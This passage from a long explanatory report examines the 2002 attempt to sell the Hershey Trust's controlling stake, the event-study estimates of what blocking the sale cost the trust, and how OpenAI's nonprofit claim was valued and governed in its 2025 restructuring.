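Fisher's lawyers argued that the public at large is "the ultimate beneficiary and real party in interest of all charitable trusts". On this view, trustees may not run a charity in a way that injures the public, and Fisher counted job losses in central Pennsylvania as an injury. The trustees answered that the public benefits from a charitable trust only when the trust achieves its particular purpose. They said Pennsylvanians gain from the Hershey trust because it educates children who lack adequate care, and someone whose job depends on the company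 is no more a beneficiary than any other citizen.

Morgan cited three Pennsylvania cases that helped the state because the judges had described charitable property as partly public, or the general public as the party that charities serve. Pellegrini, the one dissenter on appeal in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, looked at what those judges had decided. One court declined to enforce a donor's wish that no trustee be married to a non-Protestant. Another held that heirs could not close an orphans' home and take back the land without making the public a party to the case. The third let money go to scholarships because a will had left too little to build a naval school. On Pellegrini's reading, none of these cases lets an attorney general use a charity to pursue a goal outside the trust.

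The deed supports the trustees too. It reserved the income for the school and gave the trustees full power to invest in any securities that they and the school's managers considered safe. Its two clauses about the local area keep the school in Derry Township, where the town of Hershey lies, and favour children from nearby. Neither gives the company's workers or neighbours a claim on the shares. Opponents of the sale read the preference for local children as a sign that Milton Hershey meant the whole community to benefit. Klick and Sitkoff find it equally plausible that he wanted to care for orphans, starting with those nearby.

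Morgan's stronger point was about what Hershey did. Hershey kept control of the company inside the trust from 1918 until he died in 1945, and a small local trust company that he owned administered the trust. In 1935 he also set up a foundation to train residents of Derry Township, and later a trust that subsidises the township's schools. Morgan took these gifts as evidence of Hershey's concern for the town, but they could equally show that when Hershey wanted to give the town money, he did it through a separate trust.

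Morgan also thought the sale "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust", since the school's income had always exceeded its costs. The trustees themselves had told him in 1999, when they wanted to spend surplus income on a research institute, that the trust had more than enough to run the school forever. He turned them down, finding that the Hersheys' dominant intent was to care for as many children as the income would permit. That finding is hard to reconcile with his 2002 opinion, because if the school should take as many children as it can afford, a richer trust should mean more pupils.

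No court ever chose between the two arguments. Colins (2002), writing for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, called the limits of the attorney general's authority an important issue but not the focus of the appeal. The judges asked only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for a temporary order. They told him to decide the merits within 30 days, but by then the trustees had abandoned the sale.

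### A law for the community

Pennsylvania's legislature passed a statute that settled the question the judges had left open. Fisher's office had begun drafting a bill in August, and the governor signed the final version on 6 November. It required trustees of charitable trusts, when making investment decisions, to consider an asset's economic effect, as a principal business, on the community. A trust like Hershey's also had to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control.

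If the attorney general objected, the trustees had to prove that the sale was necessary either to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charity's purpose. They had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. The Hershey trustees would probably have failed this test in 2002, even with a good price, because the company was healthy and the school was rich.

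When Pennsylvania adopted modern investment rules in 1999, it took the unusual step of exempting older trusts from the explicit duty to diversify. The trustees' adviser did not know this when he testified. Klick and Sitkoff think the general duty to invest prudently would usually require diversification anyway. After 2002 the state went further, with a new law that the legal scholar Mark Sidel, quoted by Klick and Sitkoff, called a "position seemingly taken by no other state". *Prudence Perverted* (Dale, 2006) describes the legislature as having in effect ratified Fisher's "ill-advised position". The majority leader of the state Senate explained the purpose by saying, "We have to be active and protect our economic assets," although those assets belonged to a children's charity and the company's other shareholders.

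### Attorneys general and local interests

Fisher told a television interviewer that he was "fighting for the people of Hershey and the people of central Pennsylvania". He also said that his campaign for governor had nothing to do with his opposition to the sale. Within weeks, one of his advertisements credited him with saving 6,000 jobs by opposing it. Neither the quoted remark nor the advertisement's claim about jobs mentions the school's pupils.

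Fisher's position was consistent. His office had never asked for a sale, and he offered the trustees other ways to diversify. His lawyers conceded in court that the trust was imprudently undiversified, and argued only that nothing had to change within days or weeks. But if he had been acting for the pupils, he would have needed a reason why they were better off if the trust refused a high price, and effects on the town were not such a reason.

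According to Brody's *Whose Public?*, all three branches of Pennsylvania's government, not just one candidate, together pressed the trust into keeping the company. She writes that donors often think locally, which tempts an attorney general to treat all of a charity's assets as tied to the place where it began.

Brody found the same tendency in other states. An Illinois art foundation in financial trouble considered moving to Washington, D.C. After the attorney general intervened, it dropped the idea and planned to lend its main works to a Chicago museum. When a hospital chain bid $1.125 billion for a charity that operated in Missouri and Kansas, both attorneys general sued to remove the charity's board. The settlement gave each state its own foundation to spend part of the proceeds. New York let its nonprofit Blue Cross insurer become a for-profit company on condition that 95% of the proceeds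 went to the state.

Brody warns that these prominent cases may not be typical, since most such disputes settle without publicity. She worries about those settlements because hardly anyone has standing to complain that an attorney general has gone too far, and a charity that could fight usually prefers a quiet agreement. Conditions that favor local interests may therefore go unchallenged, as did California's condition that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

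The American Law Institute, which drafts influential summaries of American law, later used a thinly disguised Hershey as an example in its draft principles for nonprofits. In the example the board may sell, because keeping the company is not one of the school's purposes. (Brody was the reporter for that project, so the draft is not independent support for her view.)

### What the pupils' trust lost

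Klick and Sitkoff estimated how much favouring the town cost the school with an event study, which uses share prices to measure the effect of news. They reasoned that effective trustees would already have used the trust's 77% of the votes to make the managers run the company well. News that the trust was selling should then have left the share price unchanged, or lowered it because the other shareholders would be losing a useful monitor. If the price rose, investors must have expected to gain from the trust's departure.

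The researchers first fixed the dates on which important news came out, by reading every story that mentioned Hershey in three newspapers over almost four months. They then recorded how much the shares moved on each day. Next they worked out how much the shares would have moved anyway, using this formula:

expected return = λ + φ × return on the S&P 500

Here φ is how strongly Hershey's shares usually move with the market, and λ is their usual return on a day when the market is flat. Both were estimated from the 100 trading days before the announcement. Subtracting the expected return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return, the part that the market does not explain. This was compared with ordinary daily noise, which for Hershey had a standard deviation of about 1.2%. If abnormal returns follow a bell curve, they will fall more than about two standard deviations from zero by chance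 on one day in twenty.

| Date (2002) | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Sale plan becomes public | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% | 21.3 |
| 4 September | Judge issues injunction | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% | −3.9 |
| 5 September | Trustees appeal | 2.5% | −0.6% | 3.0% | 2.5 |
| 18 September | First trading day after trustees withdraw | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% | −9.8 |

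(Rounding explains the small mismatches.) No other day between the announcement and the withdrawal had a price change that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The share price moved on the day Judge Morgan issued his order, although he had dismissed the argument that the order would move it, writing that guessing about this was "for the gambler, not for this Court".

The researchers multiplied the company's market value of $10.7 billion by 25.5%, which gave a loss to all shareholders of $2.7 billion. The trust owned 32% of the shares, so its part of the loss was $864 million, which they rounded down to $850 million. That was about 15% of the trust's total assets.

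This method overstates the loss because it applies the 25.5% rise to $10.7 billion, the company's value at the end of 25 July, after the jump. The correct base is the value before the jump, about $8.5 billion at $62.50 a share. A 25.5% rise on that is $2.2 billion, of which the trust's part is about $700 million.

### Checks on a study of one company

Most event studies average over many companies, so unrelated news at any one of them has little effect on the result. With one company, a coincidence could look like an effect. Klick and Sitkoff re-estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved, using periods before and after the sale attempt, using other market indexes, and leaving out the weeks of a strike that had ended in June. The results barely changed.

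Shares in three rivals, Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra, also rose unusually on 25 July, so some of Hershey's jump may have come from other news about the industry. Adjusting for the rivals' movements reduced the study's estimate of Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%. None of the rivals fell sharply when the trustees called off the sale, so industry news is a less likely explanation for Hershey's drop that day.

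The most convincing check compared these results with ordinary days. The researchers ran the same calculation on 600 randomly chosen days in the years around the sale attempt and counted how often results this large appeared. The rise on 25 July remained significant at below the 0.1% level and the fall on 18 September at the 0.2% level. The drop on the day of the injunction reached only the 9% level, which is too weak for most researchers to rely on. Across about 550 daily results for six competitors, the largest abnormal return was 8.9 standard deviations, smaller than Hershey's on either 25 July or 18 September.

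The researchers also used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds even if returns do not follow a bell curve. It puts the chance of a result more than *a* standard deviations from the average at no more than 1/*a*². For 25 July that limit is 1/21.25², or about 0.2%, and for 18 September it is about 1%. These figures depend on having measured normal volatility correctly, and Hershey's shares had been volatile, with abnormal returns on six of the ten trading days before the announcement. The shares rose on the last two of those days, perhaps because word had leaked, though the company had also just reported good earnings. The researchers left those gains out.

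The direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Its size depends on which prices one compares:

| Basis for the estimate | Loss to all shareholders | The trust's 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure: 25.5% of the value after the news | $2.7 billion | about $850 million |
| 25.5% of the value before the news | $2.2 billion | about $700 million |
| 22.6% of the value before the news, allowing for rivals | $1.9 billion | about $600 million |
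| Fall on withdrawal: 11.8% of the previous day's value | $1.2 billion | about $400 million |
| Wrigley's bid of $89 a share against $62.50 | $3.6 billion | about $1.2 billion |

The fall in the share price on withdrawal probably gives too low an estimate of the trust's loss, because the shares had already been falling for weeks as a sale looked less likely. The Wrigley figure may be too high, because a buyer's managers sometimes overpay. A loss of $600 million to $700 million seems the most reasonable estimate.

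### Gains, transfers and jobs

A higher share price does not always mean new wealth. Investors may have expected a buyer to run Hershey better. They may also have expected a buyer whose managers would overpay to build a bigger empire, in which case Hershey's shareholders would gain what the buyer's shareholders lost. Or the trustees may have made the company too cautious. Klick and Sitkoff give the example of a choice between a project that certainly earns $100 and one with a 60% chance of earning $200. The second is worth $120 on average, and shareholders who own many companies would prefer it, but trustees who depend on one company might take the $100.

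The source of the gain makes no difference to the school, since the trust would have had the money in every case. It matters a great deal to Klick and Sitkoff's larger claim that blocking the sale cost society $2.7 billion. If part of the premium was an overpayment, or reflected savings that would have come at the expense of laid-off workers, the loss to society was smaller than the loss to shareholders. An attorney general acting for the school doesn't need to rely on that claim.

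Using the trust to protect jobs was expensive, although jobs are a proper concern for a state and a factory closing can ruin a small town. The published loss comes to $62,000 per Hershey worker, and the lower estimate of $700 million comes to about $51,000. The protection also did not last. In early 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, lay off 1,500 workers (12% of the total) and open a factory in Mexico. Nobody can know whether Wrigley would have kept its promise about the local factories longer.

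A better objection is that the money might never have reached any children. Klick and Sitkoff accept that another $850 million would not have changed the school's ability to pay its running costs, and the school later planned to grow only from about 1,700 pupils to 2,000 by 2013. The study measures the trust's loss, but the children's loss depends on whether the trustees would have used a larger fund to admit more of them, and the trustees' record gives little reason to assume so. Klick and Sitkoff would deal with that separately, by letting courts extend a charity's purpose, for example to similar schools elsewhere, when it has far more money than it can use.

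Hershey's later share price gives mixed evidence. It returned to its summer 2002 level within about a year, though other chocolate companies' shares were rising too. In October 2007 the chair of the trust's board complained that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. He had been one of the lawyers advising the sale's opponents, and under him the trust still promised to keep control of the company. His comparison leaves out dividends and covers less than six years, so a different end date might change the result. The case for diversifying doesn't depend on how the shares later did, since nobody could know that in 2002 and the school stood to suffer if Hershey did badly.

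### What to check before opposing or approving a sale

The reviewer should first check whom the founding document names as beneficiaries and whether keeping the company is part of the charity's purpose. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* draws parallels between the Hershey Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, but the two differ on both points. For the Hershey school, the company was a source of income that other investments could replace. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is about how AI is developed, and control of the company is its main means of influencing that, so a high price could not by itself justify giving up control. Fisher's claim that the public is the ultimate beneficiary also fits the OpenAI Foundation much better than it fitted the Hershey trust, although the public in OpenAI's case is not limited to one state's residents.

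Selling a company can lower a charity's risk and bring it a higher price, but the charity may be able to lower its risk without giving up control. Morgan reasonably asked why the trustees had not considered selling only some of their shares. In the earlier hypothetical company with 100 shares, the charity holds 25 shares with ten votes each. If shares lose their extra votes when sold, the charity could sell 15 and still cast 100 of the 190 remaining votes. It would have spread most of its risk and kept control, but it would probably have missed the premium that a buyer pays for the whole company. The reviewer should ask the trustees for figures on both options.

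The injunction came ten days before the deadline for bids, so Morgan was weighing predicted layoffs against an unknown price. He feared that a sale, once signed, would be impossible to undo. Pellegrini objected that the order barred even an "understanding" with a buyer, which left the trustees unable to bring a finished agreement to court. A narrower order could have met both concerns by letting the trustees negotiate and sign a contract that would take effect only if the court approved it. The judge could then have weighed Wrigley's $89 offer and its promise about the factories.

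The reviewer can still consider jobs, provided that protecting them does not cost the charity money. If two bids are worth about the same to the beneficiaries, the reviewer can reasonably prefer the one with firmer commitments to workers. The reviewer can also press every bidder for such commitments during the auction. Wrigley made its promise while the trustees could still choose among bidders.

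An attorney general who opposes a sale should estimate in writing what blocking it will cost the beneficiaries and explain what they get in return. In 2002 the share price gave a rough estimate within a day of the announcement. If the attorney general is also running for office, the court could appoint an independent person to represent only the beneficiaries. The Hershey pupils had no such representative in 2002, and the two parties who claimed to act for them were on opposite sides.

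## Pricing the charity's share when a company is restructured

In the Hershey sale, outside buyers made bids and the stock market reacted within a day, so anyone could see roughly what the trust's shares were worth. A restructuring may produce neither outside bids nor a market reaction. Managers and investors propose to swap the charity's old claim on the company for a new one, and the smaller the new claim, the more is left for them. If the charity's directors accept too little, no money visibly leaves its accounts, and it may even look richer afterwards.

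### How to price a claim

The valuer first has to establish what the charity owns. It may hold ordinary shares, votes, or a right to whatever profit remains after others have taken their part, and these can differ enormously in value. The valuation date also matters, because if the charity's board let investors take a larger part of the profit a year before the review, a valuer who starts from today's terms will miss that loss.

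The usual method is to forecast the company's profits and discount them to what they are worth today. The managers make the forecasts. They gain from low ones if they are about to own more of the company, and from high ones when they raise money from investors. An attorney general should therefore hire the valuer, at the company's expense, and compare the forecasts given to the valuer with those shown to investors at about the same time.

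The charity's board often has a fairness opinion, in which an investment bank states that the price falls within a reasonable range. The range can be wide, and a price within it may not be the most that a buyer would pay. A rival bid can show that someone would pay more, even if the board has good reasons to refuse it.

Control has to be priced separately, because buyers usually pay more per share for a company they will control than for a small holding. A charity that gives up its votes should be paid for them, unlike one that keeps them all. In many restructurings the charity keeps some powers and loses others, and the valuer has to price the ones it loses.

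Underpricing often becomes clear only when the company is later resold or listed at a much higher price. Earlier signs are that the board refuses to talk to other bidders, managers buy shares cheaply in the same deal, or the parties agree on a fixed sum long before closing while the company's value is rising. Later growth is weaker evidence, since it may come from the new owners' work or from luck. A charity that takes shares as part of its payment gains from the growth whatever its cause.

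### Health plans and the Irvine Company

Many American nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s, and their managers often proposed how much charity should receive. In California, Health Net's managers first put the charity's claim at roughly $100 million. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, insisted on more. In 1992 a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received about $300 million and 80% of the company's equity. The regulator let executives buy the other 20% for about $1.5 million, a price that valued all the equity at $7.5 million. Within a few years the executives' shares were worth hundreds of millions.

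Blue Cross of California moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary and at first argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit parent still existed and owned most of the shares. Regulators and legislators disagreed. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, two foundations eventually received more than $3 billion in stock.

A regulator can also reject a deal. CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for the Maryland area, agreed to convert and sell itself to WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California, for about $1.3 billion. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal, and CareFirst remained a nonprofit. Larsen faulted the board for how it chose a buyer and sought a price, and for the large payments executives stood to receive.

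Rival bidders can raise the price a charity receives for its company, as the sale of the Irvine Company shows. The James Irvine Foundation owned a majority of the company, which held a vast ranch south of Los Angeles, and a 1969 federal tax law pressed private foundations to reduce such holdings. The oil company Mobil first offered roughly $200 million for the whole company. The founder's granddaughter, Joan Irvine Smith, a minority shareholder, went to court, and after a bidding contest the company was sold in 1977 for about $337 million to a group that included Smith and the developer Donald Bren. In 1983 Bren bought out most of his partners at a price that valued the company at about $1 billion. Some of that increase came from a boom in California land prices, so it doesn't prove that the foundation sold too cheaply. But Mobil's first offer was clearly too low, and the foundation learned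 this only because there were other bidders.

OpenAI rejected the comparison with the health plans in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), arguing that the nonprofit was not converting and that the older cases relied on a California statute about health facilities. The statute indeed doesn't cover AI companies, but the argument about conversion is weaker because it resembles one that Blue Cross of California made and lost. Whether or not a nonprofit "converts", it needs to know what it is giving up when it exchanges one claim on a company for another.

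### What OpenAI's nonprofit owned

Under what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" arrangement, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any returns beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so in an example from Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The nonprofit would therefore get most of the money in the best outcomes and little in the ordinary ones.

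OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's main assets as two stakes. The first was a capped stake like the investors', which the nonprofit received in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the new company. The lawyers say an independent valuer set the value. Press reports in 2023 put this stake at about 2%. The second was the residual, the right to everything above the caps. If the caps add up to C and the company eventually pays out V, the residual is worth V − C, or nothing if V is less than C.

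The public has never learned C. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI said only that later investors would have different caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The post also cites 2023 reports in The Economist and The Information that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

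If that change took effect, it was very expensive for the nonprofit, because a cap that grows 20% a year doubles in about four years and is more than six times as large after ten. A reviewer would want to know whether the nonprofit's board agreed to the change and got anything in return, since a valuation that started from the higher caps would not count the loss from raising them.

One reason for the change may be that investors were close to reaching the original caps on their returns. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would reach a 100-fold cap by the time the company was valued at $300 billion, as it was in 2025.

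### What it received in 2025

The proposed value of the nonprofit's stake changed a great deal during the talks. In January 2025 the press reported a figure of about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at 9% to 19% of the company, based on valuations of $340 billion in the funding round then being discussed and $157 billion in the previous one. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* mentions a possible bid of $40 billion. By September, Taylor promised more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. The October exchange gave the nonprofit 26%, worth about $130 billion with the company valued at $500 billion.

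Much of the rise from $30 billion to $130 billion came from the company's growth. At $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share added between $35 billion and $85 billion. The public record does not show how much of that gain the attorneys general won.

Microsoft's share fell from 32.5% to 27%, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce*, but its new shares have no cap. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

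The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or more than about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above the set price at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the formula.

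The Foundation held $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to its first tax filing since the exchange (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The rights, presumably the warrant, made up $26.8 billion of this. If the other $140.2 billion, its equity, was still 26% of the company, the filing implies that the company was worth about $540 billion. The rights add another 5% of that value, for a total of about 31%.

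The $26.8 billion depends heavily on assumptions. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing such rights, uses the current share price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how widely its price swings). Suppose the set price is ten times today's share price, 15 years remain and interest is 4%. Each right is then worth about 36% of a share if volatility is 50% a year, but only about 8% if it is 30%. To be worth $26.8 billion, the warrant would have to cover about 14% of the company at the higher volatility and about 65% at the lower. Nobody would have granted a warrant for 65% of the company, so the Foundation's accountants either assumed large swings or know of terms more favorable to the Foundation.

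A press report also suggests easier terms. The Information, as quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, reported, citing someone involved in the talks, that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a company value of $5 trillion. Because $5 trillion is ten times $500 billion, a right to buy at ten times the original price would be worth nothing at that point. The report therefore makes sense only if reaching the milestone releases a block of shares cheaply, or if the set price is lower than it appears.

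The stake has since grown in value. New investors put in $122 billion in March 2026, valuing the company at $730 billion before their investment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares and the company issued few other new ones, the stake was worth about $190 billion at that price, and the Foundation's share of the company fell to about 22%.

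### The old and new claims compared

The table below is an illustration rather than a valuation. It assumes that the company pays out its whole value at once, and it leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake, the warrant and any new shares. The first set of caps totals about $272 billion, the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate for OpenAI. The second totals $1 trillion, roughly what $272 billion becomes after seven years of 20% annual increases.

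| Final value of the company | Old claim if caps total $272 billion | Old claim if caps total $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

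The two claims are equal where V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, which is about $370 billion with the lower caps and about $1.35 trillion with the higher ones. Below that value the nonprofit is better off with the shares. Above it, the old claim is soon worth several times as much as the shares. The warrant would narrow the gap only at values near the bottom of the table or beyond it.

Looking up today's company value in the table undervalues the old claim, because today's value is an average over many possible futures. If the company has a one in ten chance of ending up worth $5 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, its average value is $500 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, the table shows the old claim at zero for a $500 billion company, yet on average the claim pays a tenth of $4 trillion, or $400 billion. The 26% stake pays $130 billion on average. If the company were certain to be worth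 $500 billion, the old claim would pay nothing and the stake would still pay $130 billion. The valuer therefore needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, and for an AI company people disagree about that far more than about the average.

### Who checked the price

OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The Kirby rules give considerable weight to approval by independent directors. The 2019 structure went further by letting only directors without a financial stake vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. An attorney general could ask whether the board still followed that rule in 2025, and who voted.

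Delaware also hired its own advisers, the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Co., to support its fraud and consumer protection director in talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). A spokesman said the office seldom intervenes in this way and usually does so over nonprofit hospitals, so it had good reason to bring in bankers. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among its aims, but it did not publish Moelis's analysis or say what Moelis thought the nonprofit's old claim was worth.

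In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agrees not to object to the deal "in reliance on" a list of representations by OpenAI, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view to the NFP" (the charity). The memorandum gives no figure for the charity's old claim, although it mentions advisers to the attorney general, who may have checked the numbers privately. The promise not to object depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's information. That protects the state if the information was false, but a company can sincerely believe in a price that favours its investors.

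The public therefore knows the result but not the caps, the forecasts, the warrant's terms or any adviser's range of values. Some of the figures must exist, because before the exchange OpenAI's accounts treated certain investors' rights as debts and revalued them as the company grew. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, reports that this produced a charge of about $30 billion in the audited accounts for 2025, so auditors had accepted a value for at least some of the investors' claims. A valuer pricing the nonprofit's residual would start by subtracting such claims from the company's value.

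In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, made a rival bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest, about three times the $30 billion reported the month before. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising, and said it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not selling control. Both objections have some merit. Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, so the price may have been partly tactical, and a buyer of control pays for more than a share of the profits. Even so, a reviewer should have asked for an explanation of the gap, and any figure near $30 billion would have been hard to defend after the bid.

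### The dispute over what the nonprofit gave up

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI's nonprofit sold its largest possible gain. Greg Brockman had written that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the loss at more than $250 billion in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, and thinks one could argue for more than $500 billion. Public Citizen had already asked both attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*.

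Mowshowitz's lower figure is possible at the prices investors were paying. It would mean that the nonprofit's old claim was worth at least $380 billion, or about three quarters of a $500 billion company. His higher figure would make the claim worth more than $630 billion. He accepts that the $500 billion already included the nonprofit's share, so the higher figure holds only if investors were badly undervaluing OpenAI. The market price is an imperfect test, though, because people who bought in 2025 probably expected the profit caps to be removed.

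Obsolete makes a simpler argument that doesn't require estimating the company's future. The caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors who wanted them removed must have thought this might happen. The argument is persuasive that the nonprofit lost value, since for a company of a given size, anything investors gained from uncapped shares came out of the nonprofit's share. But it gives little indication of how much the nonprofit lost.

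The best argument against the largest estimates of the nonprofit's share is that the caps on investors' profits are unknown. If the caps were rising by 20% a year and new investors kept adding to the total, the nonprofit might have waited a very long time to be paid, because everyone else had to be paid in full first. OpenAI's lawyers stressed that ordinary shares would give the nonprofit resources sooner, and a charity that wants to pay for safety research before advanced AI arrives has good reason to prefer money now. But OpenAI knows the caps and could settle much of this argument by publishing them.

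OpenAI also says it needed the money. Its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure offered no ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their investment conditional on a change to it. SoftBank's $30 billion came with such a condition. Altman added that caps made sense when one company might dominate AI but not when many compete. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disagrees, arguing that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly reduces anyone's incentive to invest. Later caps were much lower, so his point is strongest for the earliest backers, who had already invested.

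Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps in place, so the need for new capital does not explain why earlier investors should receive uncapped shares as well. Some of them could have demanded their money back if the restructuring failed, but he doubts they would have, since they had invested at valuations under $200 billion and the company was now worth $500 billion. OpenAI may have needed the consent of its older investors, especially Microsoft, which would explain giving them something but would not by itself justify the amount.

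If the old claim was worth half of a $500 billion company, it was worth $250 billion. If the new shares and warrant together are worth 31% of the company, the capital argument holds only if the restructuring itself raised the company's value to about $800 billion, 60% more than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's valuation reached $730 billion within five months, not counting the new money it raised. But Anthropic, a rival that had no such restructuring, was valued at $965 billion by the middle of 2026, so much of OpenAI's rise probably came from the AI boom.

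The last reply is that the nonprofit kept control. In his earlier *The Mask Comes Off*, Mowshowitz called a quarter of the company low even as a price for control alone, and Obsolete reports that he put that price at 20% to 40%. He was assessing a plan in which the nonprofit would lose control. Under the final terms it appoints the company's directors, so charging investors the full price of control would make them pay for something they did not get.

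The nonprofit lost some powers in OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's old role as control at the level of management. The nonprofit now has a direct veto only over safety and security decisions and a short list of major changes. It also lost a right connected with artificial general intelligence, the most valuable product OpenAI hopes to make. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded this technology, which OpenAI had said it reserved for the nonprofit to govern. According to Fortune, Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that achieve artificial general intelligence. Nobody has published a price for the lost right, and it is unclear whether the nonprofit's 26% stake was meant to cover it.

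Not For Private Gain proposes a sensible test, which is to use the projections OpenAI showed its investors to calculate what the old stakes and the right to profits above the caps would have been worth. If the new shares and the warrant are worth nearly as much, its members would be pleased with the deal. Both attorneys general could have obtained the documents for this calculation, and they could still publish the result without revealing any investor's terms.

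The group would worry about the warrant even if the price were fair. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold by a fixed date, so it gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, even though the Foundation's committee decides whether to hold back a dangerous model. An attorney general who bargains for a higher price should therefore also ask how the charity will be paid. Ordinary shares reward growth too, but they don't lose a large part of their value if a cautious year puts the warrant's target out of reach.

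## Writing the conditions: the 2025 agreements with OpenAI

When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to consider both whether the price was fair and how much power the nonprofit should keep over the business. A fair price alone would not have been enough, because the nonprofit's purpose is to influence how companies develop AI. The attorneys general set out the terms in two documents in October 2025.

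### A year of negotiation

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. Reuters reported the idea in September 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October. OpenAI confirmed the plan in late December. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff, points out that an attorney general supervises the charity, so if the charity had lost its power over the company, the attorney general would have had almost no influence on the company's behavior.

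In April 2025 more than 50 California labor and nonprofit groups asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to intervene, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to both attorneys general, argued that giving up control would itself breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Sam Altman credited civic leaders and discussions with the two offices, according to Beaty (2025).

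Later that month OpenAI told California that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the new company's directors and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to put the mission first unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires it. The talks went on through the summer. In September, after reports linking ChatGPT to suicides, both attorneys general wrote to the board that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that duty.

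OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced her decision the next day. Elon Musk's lead lawyer dismissed the outcome as a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Delaware's review had lasted more than a year by then, and the California Attorney General says his office investigated for a year and a half, though only about two weeks passed between the formal notice and California's signing.

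### The threat of a lawsuit

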